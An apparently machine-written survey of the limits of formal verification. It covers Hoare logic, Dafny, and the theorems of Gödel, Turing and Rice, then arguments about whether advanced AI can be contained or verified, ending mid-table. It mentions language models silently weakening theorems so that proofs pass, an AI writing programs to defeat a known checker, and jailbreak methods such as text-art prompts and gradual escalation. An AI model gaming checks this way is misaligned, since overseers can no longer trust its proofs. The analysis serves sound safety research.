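# Limits of Formal Proof in the Verification of Software and AI Systems

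## What a formal proof about a system shows, and what can limit it

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The system can be a program, a circuit, a communication protocol or a neural network. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, while testing, the more common way to look for errors, checks a program only on chosen inputs. Engineers have applied formal verification to flight-control software, railway signalling, compilers and operating-system kernels, and some researchers want to extend it to AI systems.

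The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the modern computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to Alan Turing's "Checking a large routine" of 1949, Robert Floyd's "Assigning meanings to programs" of 1967 and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* of 1969. The best-known objection to the idea also comes from Turing, who in 1936 had founded the theory of what computers cannot do.

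Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, describe the task as determining whether a given software system S satisfies a specification H. People who disagree about how much formal verification can do disagree about different parts of this task. Some doubt that H can express what people want, or that S describes the real system, and others doubt that any method can determine whether S satisfies H.

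### One small program and its proof

Take a program that returns the larger of two integers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  requires true
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { c := a; } else { c := b; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must make true before the program runs. Here it is `true`, so the inputs can be any two integers. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions, which must hold when the program returns. The result must be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them.

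Hoare wrote such a claim as P {Q} R, meaning that if P holds before the program Q runs, R holds on its completion. His axiom for assignment works backwards. For a statement to be true of c after the step `c := a`, the same statement must be true of a beforehand. The program has two branches, so the proof has two cases:

- If a ≥ b, the program sets c to a. Writing a for c in the postconditions gives a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and "a = a or a = b". The middle one is the condition of the branch, and the others hold of any numbers.
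- Otherwise a < b, and the program sets c to b. The postconditions become b ≥ a, b ≥ b, and "b = a or b = b", and all three hold.

That is the whole proof, and it covers infinitely many pairs of integers.

Some programs can be proved correct only with a precondition. The Dafny guide has a method that returns two values, `more` (x + y) and `less` (x − y), with the postcondition that x lies strictly between them. The verifier rejects it because y might be zero or negative. With the precondition 0 < y, the proof succeeds, but callers must then ensure that y is positive.

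Loops are harder to reason about because nobody can list all the ways a loop might run. Hoare handled them with a statement that stays true on every pass, now called a loop invariant. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction: start with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. The equation x = r + y × q is true at the start and stays true after each pass, so it is true at the end, when r is also smaller than y. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines and needs no precondition. Yet if y is 0, the loop never ends. The theorem is still true because Hoare's notation only describes the results of runs that finish. He warned that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program stops. Dafny does prove termination, except for loops that the programmer has specially marked.

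Even the proof of Max assumes that the compiler translates comparison and assignment as the axioms describe them, that the hardware carries out the translated instructions, that nothing else alters the variables while the program runs, and that the person or program that checked the proof made no mistake. Proofs can also depend on assumptions about arithmetic. Hoare pointed out that computers hold only a finite range of integers and that designers had handled overflow in at least three ways: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the largest number, or it wraps around to zero. Max is safe under all three because it only compares and copies values.

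Proofs about larger systems rely on more assumptions. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), have proved its C code correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they took on trust: about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code, the hardware, and any device that writes to memory directly. Programmers call the parts taken on trust the trusted base. The developers add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check them by other means.

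A different weakness appears if someone deletes the second `ensures` line from Max. What remains asks only for a result at least as large as both inputs, and this body satisfies it:

```
  if a >= b { c := a + 1; } else { c := b + 1; }
```

Given 3 and 5, the program returns 6, which is wrong. The verifier still correctly accepts it, because the proof that it meets the weakened specification is valid. On a machine whose integers wrap around, the program would fail even that specification, since the largest integer plus one is zero. The Dafny guide contains a similar case, an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A method that returns 0 for every input satisfies that postcondition.

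A specification can also be loose on purpose. The University of Maryland's *Getting Started with Dafny*, a set of course notes, specifies a method that may return any index between 0 and n − 1. Programmers can then change the method later without breaking the code that calls it, but nobody can prove that two calls with the same n return the same index. Symons and Horner add that a program may satisfy its specification and also do other things, such as leave a back door open to an attacker. A verifier cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight, because the difference depends on what whoever wrote the specification intended.

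### How machines find and check proofs

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write proofs and the machine checks them. A small component called the kernel does the checking, accepting or rejecting each step by fixed rules. People rarely write every step themselves and instead use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, nobody has to trust a tactic, however complicated, because its output must still pass the kernel. The same is true of proofs written by AI systems. A kernel can be very short. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching proof assistant whose entire trusted checker is 234 lines long. Relying on a theorem about a Lean program requires trusting the kernel, and applying that theorem to the compiled program requires trusting the compiler too.

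The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean can settle whether the proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the statement is the one its author intended, as with the weakened Max.

Other tools do more of the searching themselves. An SMT solver determines whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. To verify the first branch of Max, a tool uses the solver to check whether any integers satisfy a ≥ b and c = a but make some postcondition false. None exist, so the branch is verified. Dafny works this way, using a solver called Z3.

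Model checking instead treats the system as a set of states with transitions between them and searches the reachable states for one that violates the specification. Two 8-bit inputs to Max have 65,536 possible combinations, which a computer can try in an instant, but two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to try. Model checkers therefore use formulas that represent huge sets of states, or search only a fixed number of steps ahead. In the second case, finding no violation rules out violations only within those steps.

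A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, notes that either property is easy to achieve alone. A tool that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete, but neither is useful. Meyer holds that soundness matters more, since a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. He also reports the golden rule among people who build such tools, that false alarms make an analyser useless because programmers stop reading the warnings.

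Dafny gives false alarms of this sort. When it verifies a method that calls another, it uses only the called method's specification, not its body, which keeps verification fast. If the specification of an absolute-value method guarantees only a non-negative result, Dafny cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, although the program would return 3 every time. The guide gives two main causes of a failed attempt, which can be difficult to tell apart: the code may conflict with the specification, or Dafny may not be capable of finding the proof.

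### What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved

Theorems from the 1930s to the 1950s show that no tool can be automatic, sound and complete for all programs and all specifications. Much of the later argument depends on what these theorems leave open.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The first theorem states that for any consistent formal system able to carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Adding one of these unprovable statements as a new axiom does not make the system complete, because the larger system has others like it.

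The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that provability in these theorems is always relative to one formal system, and a statement that cannot be proved in one system can be proved in another. The theorems do not show, as is commonly believed, that some truths can never be proved. The standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. Some useful theories are also complete, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers with both. Each of these has a procedure that settles every question in the theory. The specification of Max only compares numbers, so it falls within the theory of whole numbers with addition alone, and Gödel's theorems do not apply to it.

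According to the halting theorem, usually credited to Turing, no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. But Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that Turing's 1936 paper never mentions halting, and that his machines run forever by design. He proved, among other things, that no method can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

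In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) extended the result from halting to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can sort all possible programs into those that return the larger of their two inputs and those that do not, even though the proof that one particular program does so took two short cases. Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions. Meyer likewise points out that, despite the halting theorem, working tools give sound answers about termination for very large classes of programs, especially when programmers supply hints.

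### Unprovable, undecidable, expensive

These results tend to run together in debate, along with a plain shortage of computing power. An unprovable statement is a single statement, and it is unprovable in some named system. Undecidability, by contrast, belongs to an infinite class of questions that no one algorithm answers correctly in every case. A lone yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense. Of two programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", one is right, even if nobody knows which. (Logicians also call an unprovable and irrefutable statement "undecidable", which does not help.)

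The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for any formal system that proves no false claims of a simple kind about the existence of numbers, certain equations in whole numbers have no solution, but the system cannot prove that they have none. A program that tries every combination of numbers and stops at the first solution to such an equation will run forever, and the system cannot prove that either. This result does not show whether such programs occur outside logic.

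Some questions have a method that would answer them but would take too long to run. Symons and Horner consider a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines. It has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30, and a computer testing a billion of them each second would need some 40 trillion years. Whether a program halts on a real machine is also such a question. Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a computer with finite memory and no outside input must eventually either stop or repeat an earlier state, so watching it for long enough would show whether it halts. However, a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Proofs often avoid checking every possibility separately, as the proof of Max did by treating infinitely many inputs in two cases. For some kinds of question, though, every known method becomes infeasible on some inputs.

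Three limits on formal proof are deductive incompleteness, undecidability and computational intractability. Gödel showed that any consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic is *deductively incomplete*, meaning that it leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Every consistent theory containing basic arithmetic is also *undecidable*. A question is *computationally intractable* when it can be decided in principle, but every known method takes infeasible time or memory on some inputs.

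*Semantic incompleteness* has two meanings. Logicians call a proof system semantically incomplete when it cannot prove some conclusion that holds in every situation where the premises hold. Gödel also proved that first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is complete in this sense. From here on, this report mostly uses the phrase more broadly, to mean that a specification or model fails to capture everything that matters about the real system. The weakened Max is an example, and so is a kernel proof that leaves out a misbehaving device. The seL4 developers say that users may still expect behaviour that the properties proved for seL4 do not capture.

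People who work on assurance for software and AI hold four broad views about which of these limits matters most. The first is that the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice rule out any general method for verifying advanced AI systems. The second is that those theorems concern arbitrary programs, and that engineers can avoid the problem by building systems in a form that makes proof possible. The third is that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, while the failures that hurt people arise where that description does not match the world. The fourth is that most of the questions worth asking about real systems can be answered in principle, but that answering them takes too much computation.

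## The view that impossibility theorems rule out general AI verification

People who hold this view argue that an advanced AI system would be useful because it could take on any task, which requires being able to write and run any program. Its safety would then depend on what those programs do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. This limit applies equally to an AI system built to check another, so faster computers and better verifiers do not remove it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that better engineering will never produce general AI that is also verifiably safe, because generality and certified safety trade off against each other. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, draws on Gödel and Turing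 to argue that complete control of such a system, meaning predicting all its actions and making it meet safety requirements in every scenario, is unattainable.

The argument assumes an idealized verifier that can read all the code, has a perfect definition of harm, and can take any finite amount of time.

### From halting to harm

The argument rests on the halting theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G runs on its own text, either output from D is wrong, so D cannot exist.

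Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carried the result over from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect the outside world, and afterwards performs some harmful action.
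3. If T stops on I, the new program goes on to the harmful action. If T never stops, the new program never gets that far and harms nobody.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops on I. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof assumes only a general programming language, unlimited memory and at least one harmful action that a program can carry out in finite time.

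Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper could still confirm if every verdict had to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program does harm, the number of steps it takes to do so is such evidence, because anyone can run the program that far and check. But not every safe program can have such evidence. If every one did, so would every program that never stops, by the construction above. One could then settle any halting question by running the program while searching for the evidence, since eventually either the program would stop or the search would succeed.

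Other requirements are harder to verify. Pérez-Acle considers a confidentiality rule, under which a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds, and a rule that every request must eventually get an answer. For either rule, no system of evidence covers all the programs that comply or all those that don't. Under the confidentiality rule, for example, if the program has published something when run with one secret but nothing so far with the other, the second run may never publish anything, which would leak information, or it may only be slow.

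He also gives a small program whose safety nobody can currently determine. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does harm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, is true. Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no counterexample, but this proves nothing about larger numbers. The example shows that the safety of a short, readable program can depend on a hard mathematical problem. But it is only one program, and a proof of the conjecture would show that it is safe.

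### Containing a superintelligence

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues covers all pairs of a program and an input. To apply it to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, they assume that such a machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They also assume that the machine's input, the state of the world, includes anything that a universal machine could run. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, which is to let a program run if it is harmless and stop it otherwise.

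They anticipate the objection that verification already works for some software, and reply that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that a superintelligence built to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under those restrictions, because it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input.

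*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that people could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, even if it surpasses humans at every task they routinely face. The response calls the unintended consequences of AI systems a great potential source of risk, but denies that computability theory makes these systems impossible to predict.

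The step from the theorem to the superintelligence also has a gap, because the ability to run any program does not by itself make a system's safety undecidable. The proof treats harm as a named operation that a program may or may not carry out. Under that definition, an interpreter that runs any program it receives, but skips that operation wherever it occurs, can simulate a universal machine and is still harmless on every input, and a reader of its code can see why. Safety is undecidable only if whether the system does harm depends on how arbitrary computations turn out. This is true of a system that runs whatever code strangers send it with full permissions, and no algorithm can sort all possible inputs to that system into harmful and harmless. Whether an advanced AI system would have to be like that is a question about design, which the theorem does not address.

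### A general solution to software verification

Symons and Horner make a broader claim about software in general. They ask for a method that works for every software system S and every specification H. The halting theorem rules this out, since H might be the requirement that S stops. But they recognise that an engineer could set such specifications aside as a special case, so they offer a second argument meant to hold even if someone solved the halting problem.

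The argument uses the logician's notion of a model, a structure in which a given set of axioms is true. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of the axioms of arithmetic. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, the same axioms have infinitely many other models with different structures, some of which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Symons and Horner hold that S satisfies H only if every model of H can be mapped onto some model of S in a way that preserves its structure. If H includes even basic arithmetic, there are infinitely many models to map, and mapping each one takes at least some minimum time, so the verification never ends. They conclude that nobody can completely verify software that has to implement arithmetic, which includes nearly all business and scientific software.

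A reviewer objected that engineers do not usually mean to include these exotic models, and that two models could count as matching if the same sentences are true in both. Symons and Horner reply that nothing in principle stops a specification from including the exotic models, and that infinite models that match in this looser sense can still differ in structure. They also describe a variant that is supposed to need only the ordinary numbers. It extends the axioms once with an unprovable sentence and once with that sentence's negation. But only one of the two sentences is true of the ordinary numbers, so any model of the other extension must be something other than the ordinary numbers.

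The weakest step is the assumption that someone has to check the models one at a time. A proof in first-order logic holds in every model of its axioms at once, much as the two-case proof of Max holds for infinitely many pairs of integers. Hoare proved his division program correct, although it implements arithmetic. Symons and Horner would answer that his proof does not meet their standard of complete verification, but a user of the program seems to lose nothing by that. They acknowledge that probably no practising scientist in the field has the goal they show to be impossible. Their main aim is philosophical, to remove the ideal of error-free software from discussions of science and ethics. The lack of a general method gives little support to that aim, because one could have error-free programs without a method that works for all programs.

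### A program that its own verifier cannot judge

The results so far concern algorithms that must always answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that a verifier allowed to answer "don't know" still misses an answer that a person could supply.

The 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, calls a system *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct, though it may abstain. A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of experience or by mistake. A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a nonzero chance of solving it too. No system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The 2025 version called an accurate system "safe", a word that suggests much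 more than never making a false claim.

The proof uses a program built around the system itself. Let A be an AI system that examines programs and reports whether they always stop. In the simplest case A is deterministic and always finishes. The program is:

```
G:
  if A(G) = "always stops"
    then loop forever
    else stop
```

If A reported that G always stops, G would loop forever and the report would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G takes the other branch and stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument to conclude that G stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot. A fuller construction covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes fail to finish.

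The person succeeds because their answer has no effect on G, not because they reason better. What G does depends on A's answer, so A cannot give the right answer without making it wrong. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could succeed for the same reason. The person's proof also relies on that assumption, and if A does make false claims, G may loop forever. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They distinguish their result from the argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be capable of insights that no machine could have.

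The same idea works for other tasks. For any time limit T, some program has a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but an accurate A must abstain on it unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. The idea also applies to whether a program enters "harmful" states, provided A always finishes and never enters such states itself. Allowing A to give probabilities does not help either. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, yet A abstains on it every time.

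How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level reasoning, under which one missed problem disqualifies a system. In the proof, that problem is G, a program that contains a copy of the system and does the opposite of what it predicts. The paper accepts that a system that misses G could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could train a successor to solve G, but the successor would then have its own G. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that programs that call the system in this way may become plausible once systems are general enough to be used inside other programs.

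### Complexity and guardrails

Two other results come from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

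Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to AI. He encodes one action of an AI system as a string containing the system's input, its output and the policy the output must obey. For a self-driving car, these might be the sensor readings, a decision to brake and a minimum stopping distance. He assumes that the policy allows many different actions, so that some of them are highly complex. He concludes that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity, however much computing power it has.

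The theorem is that, for large enough n, the verifier cannot prove the statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log n bits to write. So a program far shorter than n would output an x whose complexity is supposed to exceed n, which is a contradiction.

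This is a valid proof, but the conclusion about safety does not follow from it. The verifier cannot prove the half of the statement that concerns complexity. If a policy requires a program to return the larger of two random million-digit numbers, a verifier can confirm that the output complies by comparing digits, even though it could never prove how random the numbers are. Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each action, so that a verifier only has to check it. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with his conclusion. He defines verification as the existence of a proof in a fixed formal system, so if a compliant action had no such proof, there would be nothing to attach.

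Hasan credits the idea to Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev extends Chaitin's form of Gödel's theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from acting on unacceptable prompts. He concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will get through. He also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts but still allow far too many for anyone to test them all.

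The proof has the same gap. The checker cannot prove the true statement that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. That statement is about the

length of programs, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev even draws the prompts in his proof from the set that the policy already blocks. A policy that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, although it would make the chatbot useless.

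His practical advice does not depend on the theorem. He argues that because the proof does not show attackers how to find prompts that work, defenders can make attacks harder by continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. The attacks he cites are a better reason to do this. One hid a forbidden request in pictures made of text characters, and another gradually led the model towards forbidden material over a conversation. He also cites a study in which prompt attacks succeeded nearly every time against AI agents.

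### The objection that real machines are finite

Halting is decidable in principle on a machine with finite memory, and so are other questions about what its programs do. In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability in roughly this way, by restricting AI systems to machines that are guaranteed to halt.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, but replies that it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. All known methods for such problems take exponential time on some cases.

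The second stage concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita argues that because nobody knows what configuration such a system will adopt next, a guarantee has to cover all finite configurations, and whether it holds for all of them is again undecidable. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses the halting problem. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from its starting position, through steps that follow its rules, to a halt. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true, but if M never halts, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore eventually confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it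 never halts, which no algorithm can do.

Pérez-Acle answers the same objection more concretely. Suppose a gatekeeper must determine whether a program does harm within T steps. It can run the program for T steps, but it cannot always reach a correct verdict much sooner. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict on it that arrives well before the limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle built these programs for eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. All of them were wrong every time except the one that simulated the whole run, which was always right. For programs with m bits of memory, an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges and, in the worst case, on the order of 2^m steps.

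These replies defeat the claim that finiteness makes verification easy, but they do not show that any particular AI system is beyond verification. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies when the finite structures have no upper limit on their size. A system with a known memory limit has finitely many possible configurations, so the question is decidable, though checking them all may be infeasible. Even without a size limit, people can prove particular statements about all finite cases, for example, that Hoare's loop invariant holds for numbers of any length. The theorem rules out only a procedure that finds every such truth. The hardness result concerns the worst case over many specifications, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not make every specification intractable.

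In a separate theorem, he applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and shows that, for certain kinds of change, no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is as safe after the change as before. This theorem is also about all systems, and it may well be possible to prove whether one proposed change would leave one particular system as safe as before.

He also argues that having one AI system supervise another does not help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be equally general and would need a supervisor of its own. That may be true of a supervisor that has to reach every verdict on its own. But if the supervised system has to supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, and a small kernel can check proofs about programs much larger than itself.

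### No universal verifier

The theorems about halting, harm and self-reference show that for every verifier, there is some program on which it fails. The claim that advanced AI cannot be verified means that there is a single program on which every verifier fails. This does not follow from the theorems, because the program can be different for each verifier. For example, Panigrahy and Sharan's program G contains a copy of A, the system that fails on it, and a different system could judge G correctly.

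Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound rulebook with n bits of code, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook does not certify. This program searches for the rulebook's evidence that the program is safe, and does harm if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never contain such evidence, so the program searches forever and harms nobody. He built such a program for each of four simple rulebooks. None of the rulebooks certified its program, and the programs did nothing harmful in 100,000 steps.

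Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent turned out to be unsafe. Watching each program for eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. He left out programs whose behaviour he could not settle. Random programs are a poor guide to what engineers write, and a worse one to what a capable AI system might write if it were trying to get past a known checker. The possibility of such an AI system is the best reason to take the theorems seriously in practice, since their proofs show how to construct a program that defeats a given checker.

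Even then, the type of error matters. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods exist, but say that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Haider takes up this point and argues for managing risk instead of seeking complete control. But the theorems do not imply that a verifier must approve some harmful programs, and a sound verifier never does. They imply that it must reject, or never reach a verdict on, some safe programs. The Linux kernel uses a verifier of this kind for small extension programs and admits only those it can prove safe.

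The theorems therefore rule out one form of assurance, an automatic verifier that is always right and always reaches a verdict, whatever program it receives. If a verifier may instead reject any program it cannot verify, it will reject some useful software. How much it rejects depends partly on whether people write their programs with the verifier in mind.

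## The view that systems can be built to be provable

People who hold this view accept the theorems of Turing and Rice but think engineers seldom face the problem those theorems address. The theorems concern arbitrary programs, but engineers choose which programs to write, and whoever controls a machine can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned (does what its designers intend). They conclude that designers should build a guarantee of alignment into the architecture instead of trying to establish alignment afterwards.

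### Two claims and their quantifiers

The impossibility theorems have this form:

- **For every verifier V, there is a program P** on which V gives a wrong verdict or none (∀V ∃P).

An engineer needs something else:

- **There is a program P that does the job, and a sound verifier V** that proves P safe (∃P ∃V).

To refute the engineer's claim, someone would have to show that for every program that does the job and every sound verifier, the verifier fails to prove the program safe (∀P ∀V). The theorems show only that each verifier fails on some program, and they do not show that this program is useful. Most of the programs in the proofs are constructed only to contradict a verifier, so an engineer can reject them without giving up a useful program.

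But the engineer's claim is too easy to satisfy. For any safe program, a verifier that accepts only that program is sound, but nobody would have reason to trust it without already knowing that the program was safe. Supporters of this view need a single trustworthy verifier that, for nearly every task people care about, accepts some program that does the task. The theorems do not rule out such a verifier, but the argument about quantifiers does not show that one exists. Whether one does depends on which proofs people and machines can actually find.

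### Finding a proof and checking one

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a researcher who verifies compilers, points out that the impossibility theorems do not rule out machine-checked proof. Researchers have been building tools for such proofs since Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath in 1967.

These tools rely on proofs being much easier to check than to find. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step offers ten possible moves, there are 10^50 sequences to search, but a checker only has to read 50 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of a 300-line checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. They add that a search becomes far easier if the goal can be split in two. With two choices per step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion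 candidates, while two 20-step proofs have about two million in total.

Undecidability affects only the search for a proof. If a statement has no proof, a program that looks for one may run forever, but checking whether a given text is a proof always ends.

Nobody therefore has to trust whoever found the proof. A very capable AI system with bad intentions could write both a program and its proof, and the proof would be as reliable as one from an honest mathematician, because greater intelligence does not make a false theorem provable. So Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Their approach assumes that the checker has no bug for the AI to exploit.

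People also have to keep control of the statement that the AI proves. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. A checker would accept a proof of the weaker theorem, just as Dafny accepts the wrong program for the weakened Max. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the specification and AI to help them notice what they have left out.

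### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues suggest a way to build provable systems without searching for a new proof for each one. Designers start with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Every system they build this way also has the property.

Proponents of this view use halting as an example. One layer of a standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always finishes. Any finite stack of such layers also finishes, so this short argument covers infinitely many networks, whatever they have learned.

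Halting matters because Melo and colleagues define alignment using a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If a system never produces an output, there is nothing to judge. If a network always halts and its inputs are L bits long, it can in principle be run on all 2^L inputs and every output judged. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this would take far too long.

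Guaranteed halting makes a system's behaviour decidable when its input length is fixed, but not when its inputs can be of any length. For example, a program that checks whether a given even number satisfies Goldbach's conjecture always halts, but proving that every number passes would require proving the conjecture.

A more practical proposal is to filter the network's outputs. The judge assesses each output, and if it rejects one, the system instead returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The proof that the whole system always satisfies the judge has two cases, like the proof of Max, and does not depend on how the network works. The filter requires extra computation and sometimes returns a useless default answer. Melo and colleagues say the hard part is defining the judge.

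Agents, which call a model repeatedly and act on its outputs, can break the guarantee. The loop may never end, and a judge that assesses outputs one at a time may approve a series of steps that together cause harm. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it. They also suggest a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Unlike the counter, this works only if the system maximises its reward. They accept that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not guarantee it.

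### Proofs enforced by hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is more ambitious. They want the hardware and operating systems of powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a given specification. Proof-carrying code comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. AI would discover useful algorithms and write them in this form. Secure hardware would also control dangerous equipment. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof that what it was about to make was safe.

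The hardware closes a gap in the argument about quantifiers, which is that an engineer can reject unproved programs on her own machine but not on an attacker's. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards. They compare these to drug approval, except that the chips themselves would enforce them.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of advanced AI. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They combine this with the fact that computers have finitely many states, and conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, which a powerful AI may find. The theorem alone does not show this, because the violation might occur only in an exotic model of the kind that Symons and Horner discuss. The conclusion does hold for a finite machine with a complete description,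 because one could in principle check every state the machine can reach, and if none violated the property, the record of that check would be a proof. But the record might be far too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that a system has a flaw.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three parts, and they grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

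| Part | Role | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
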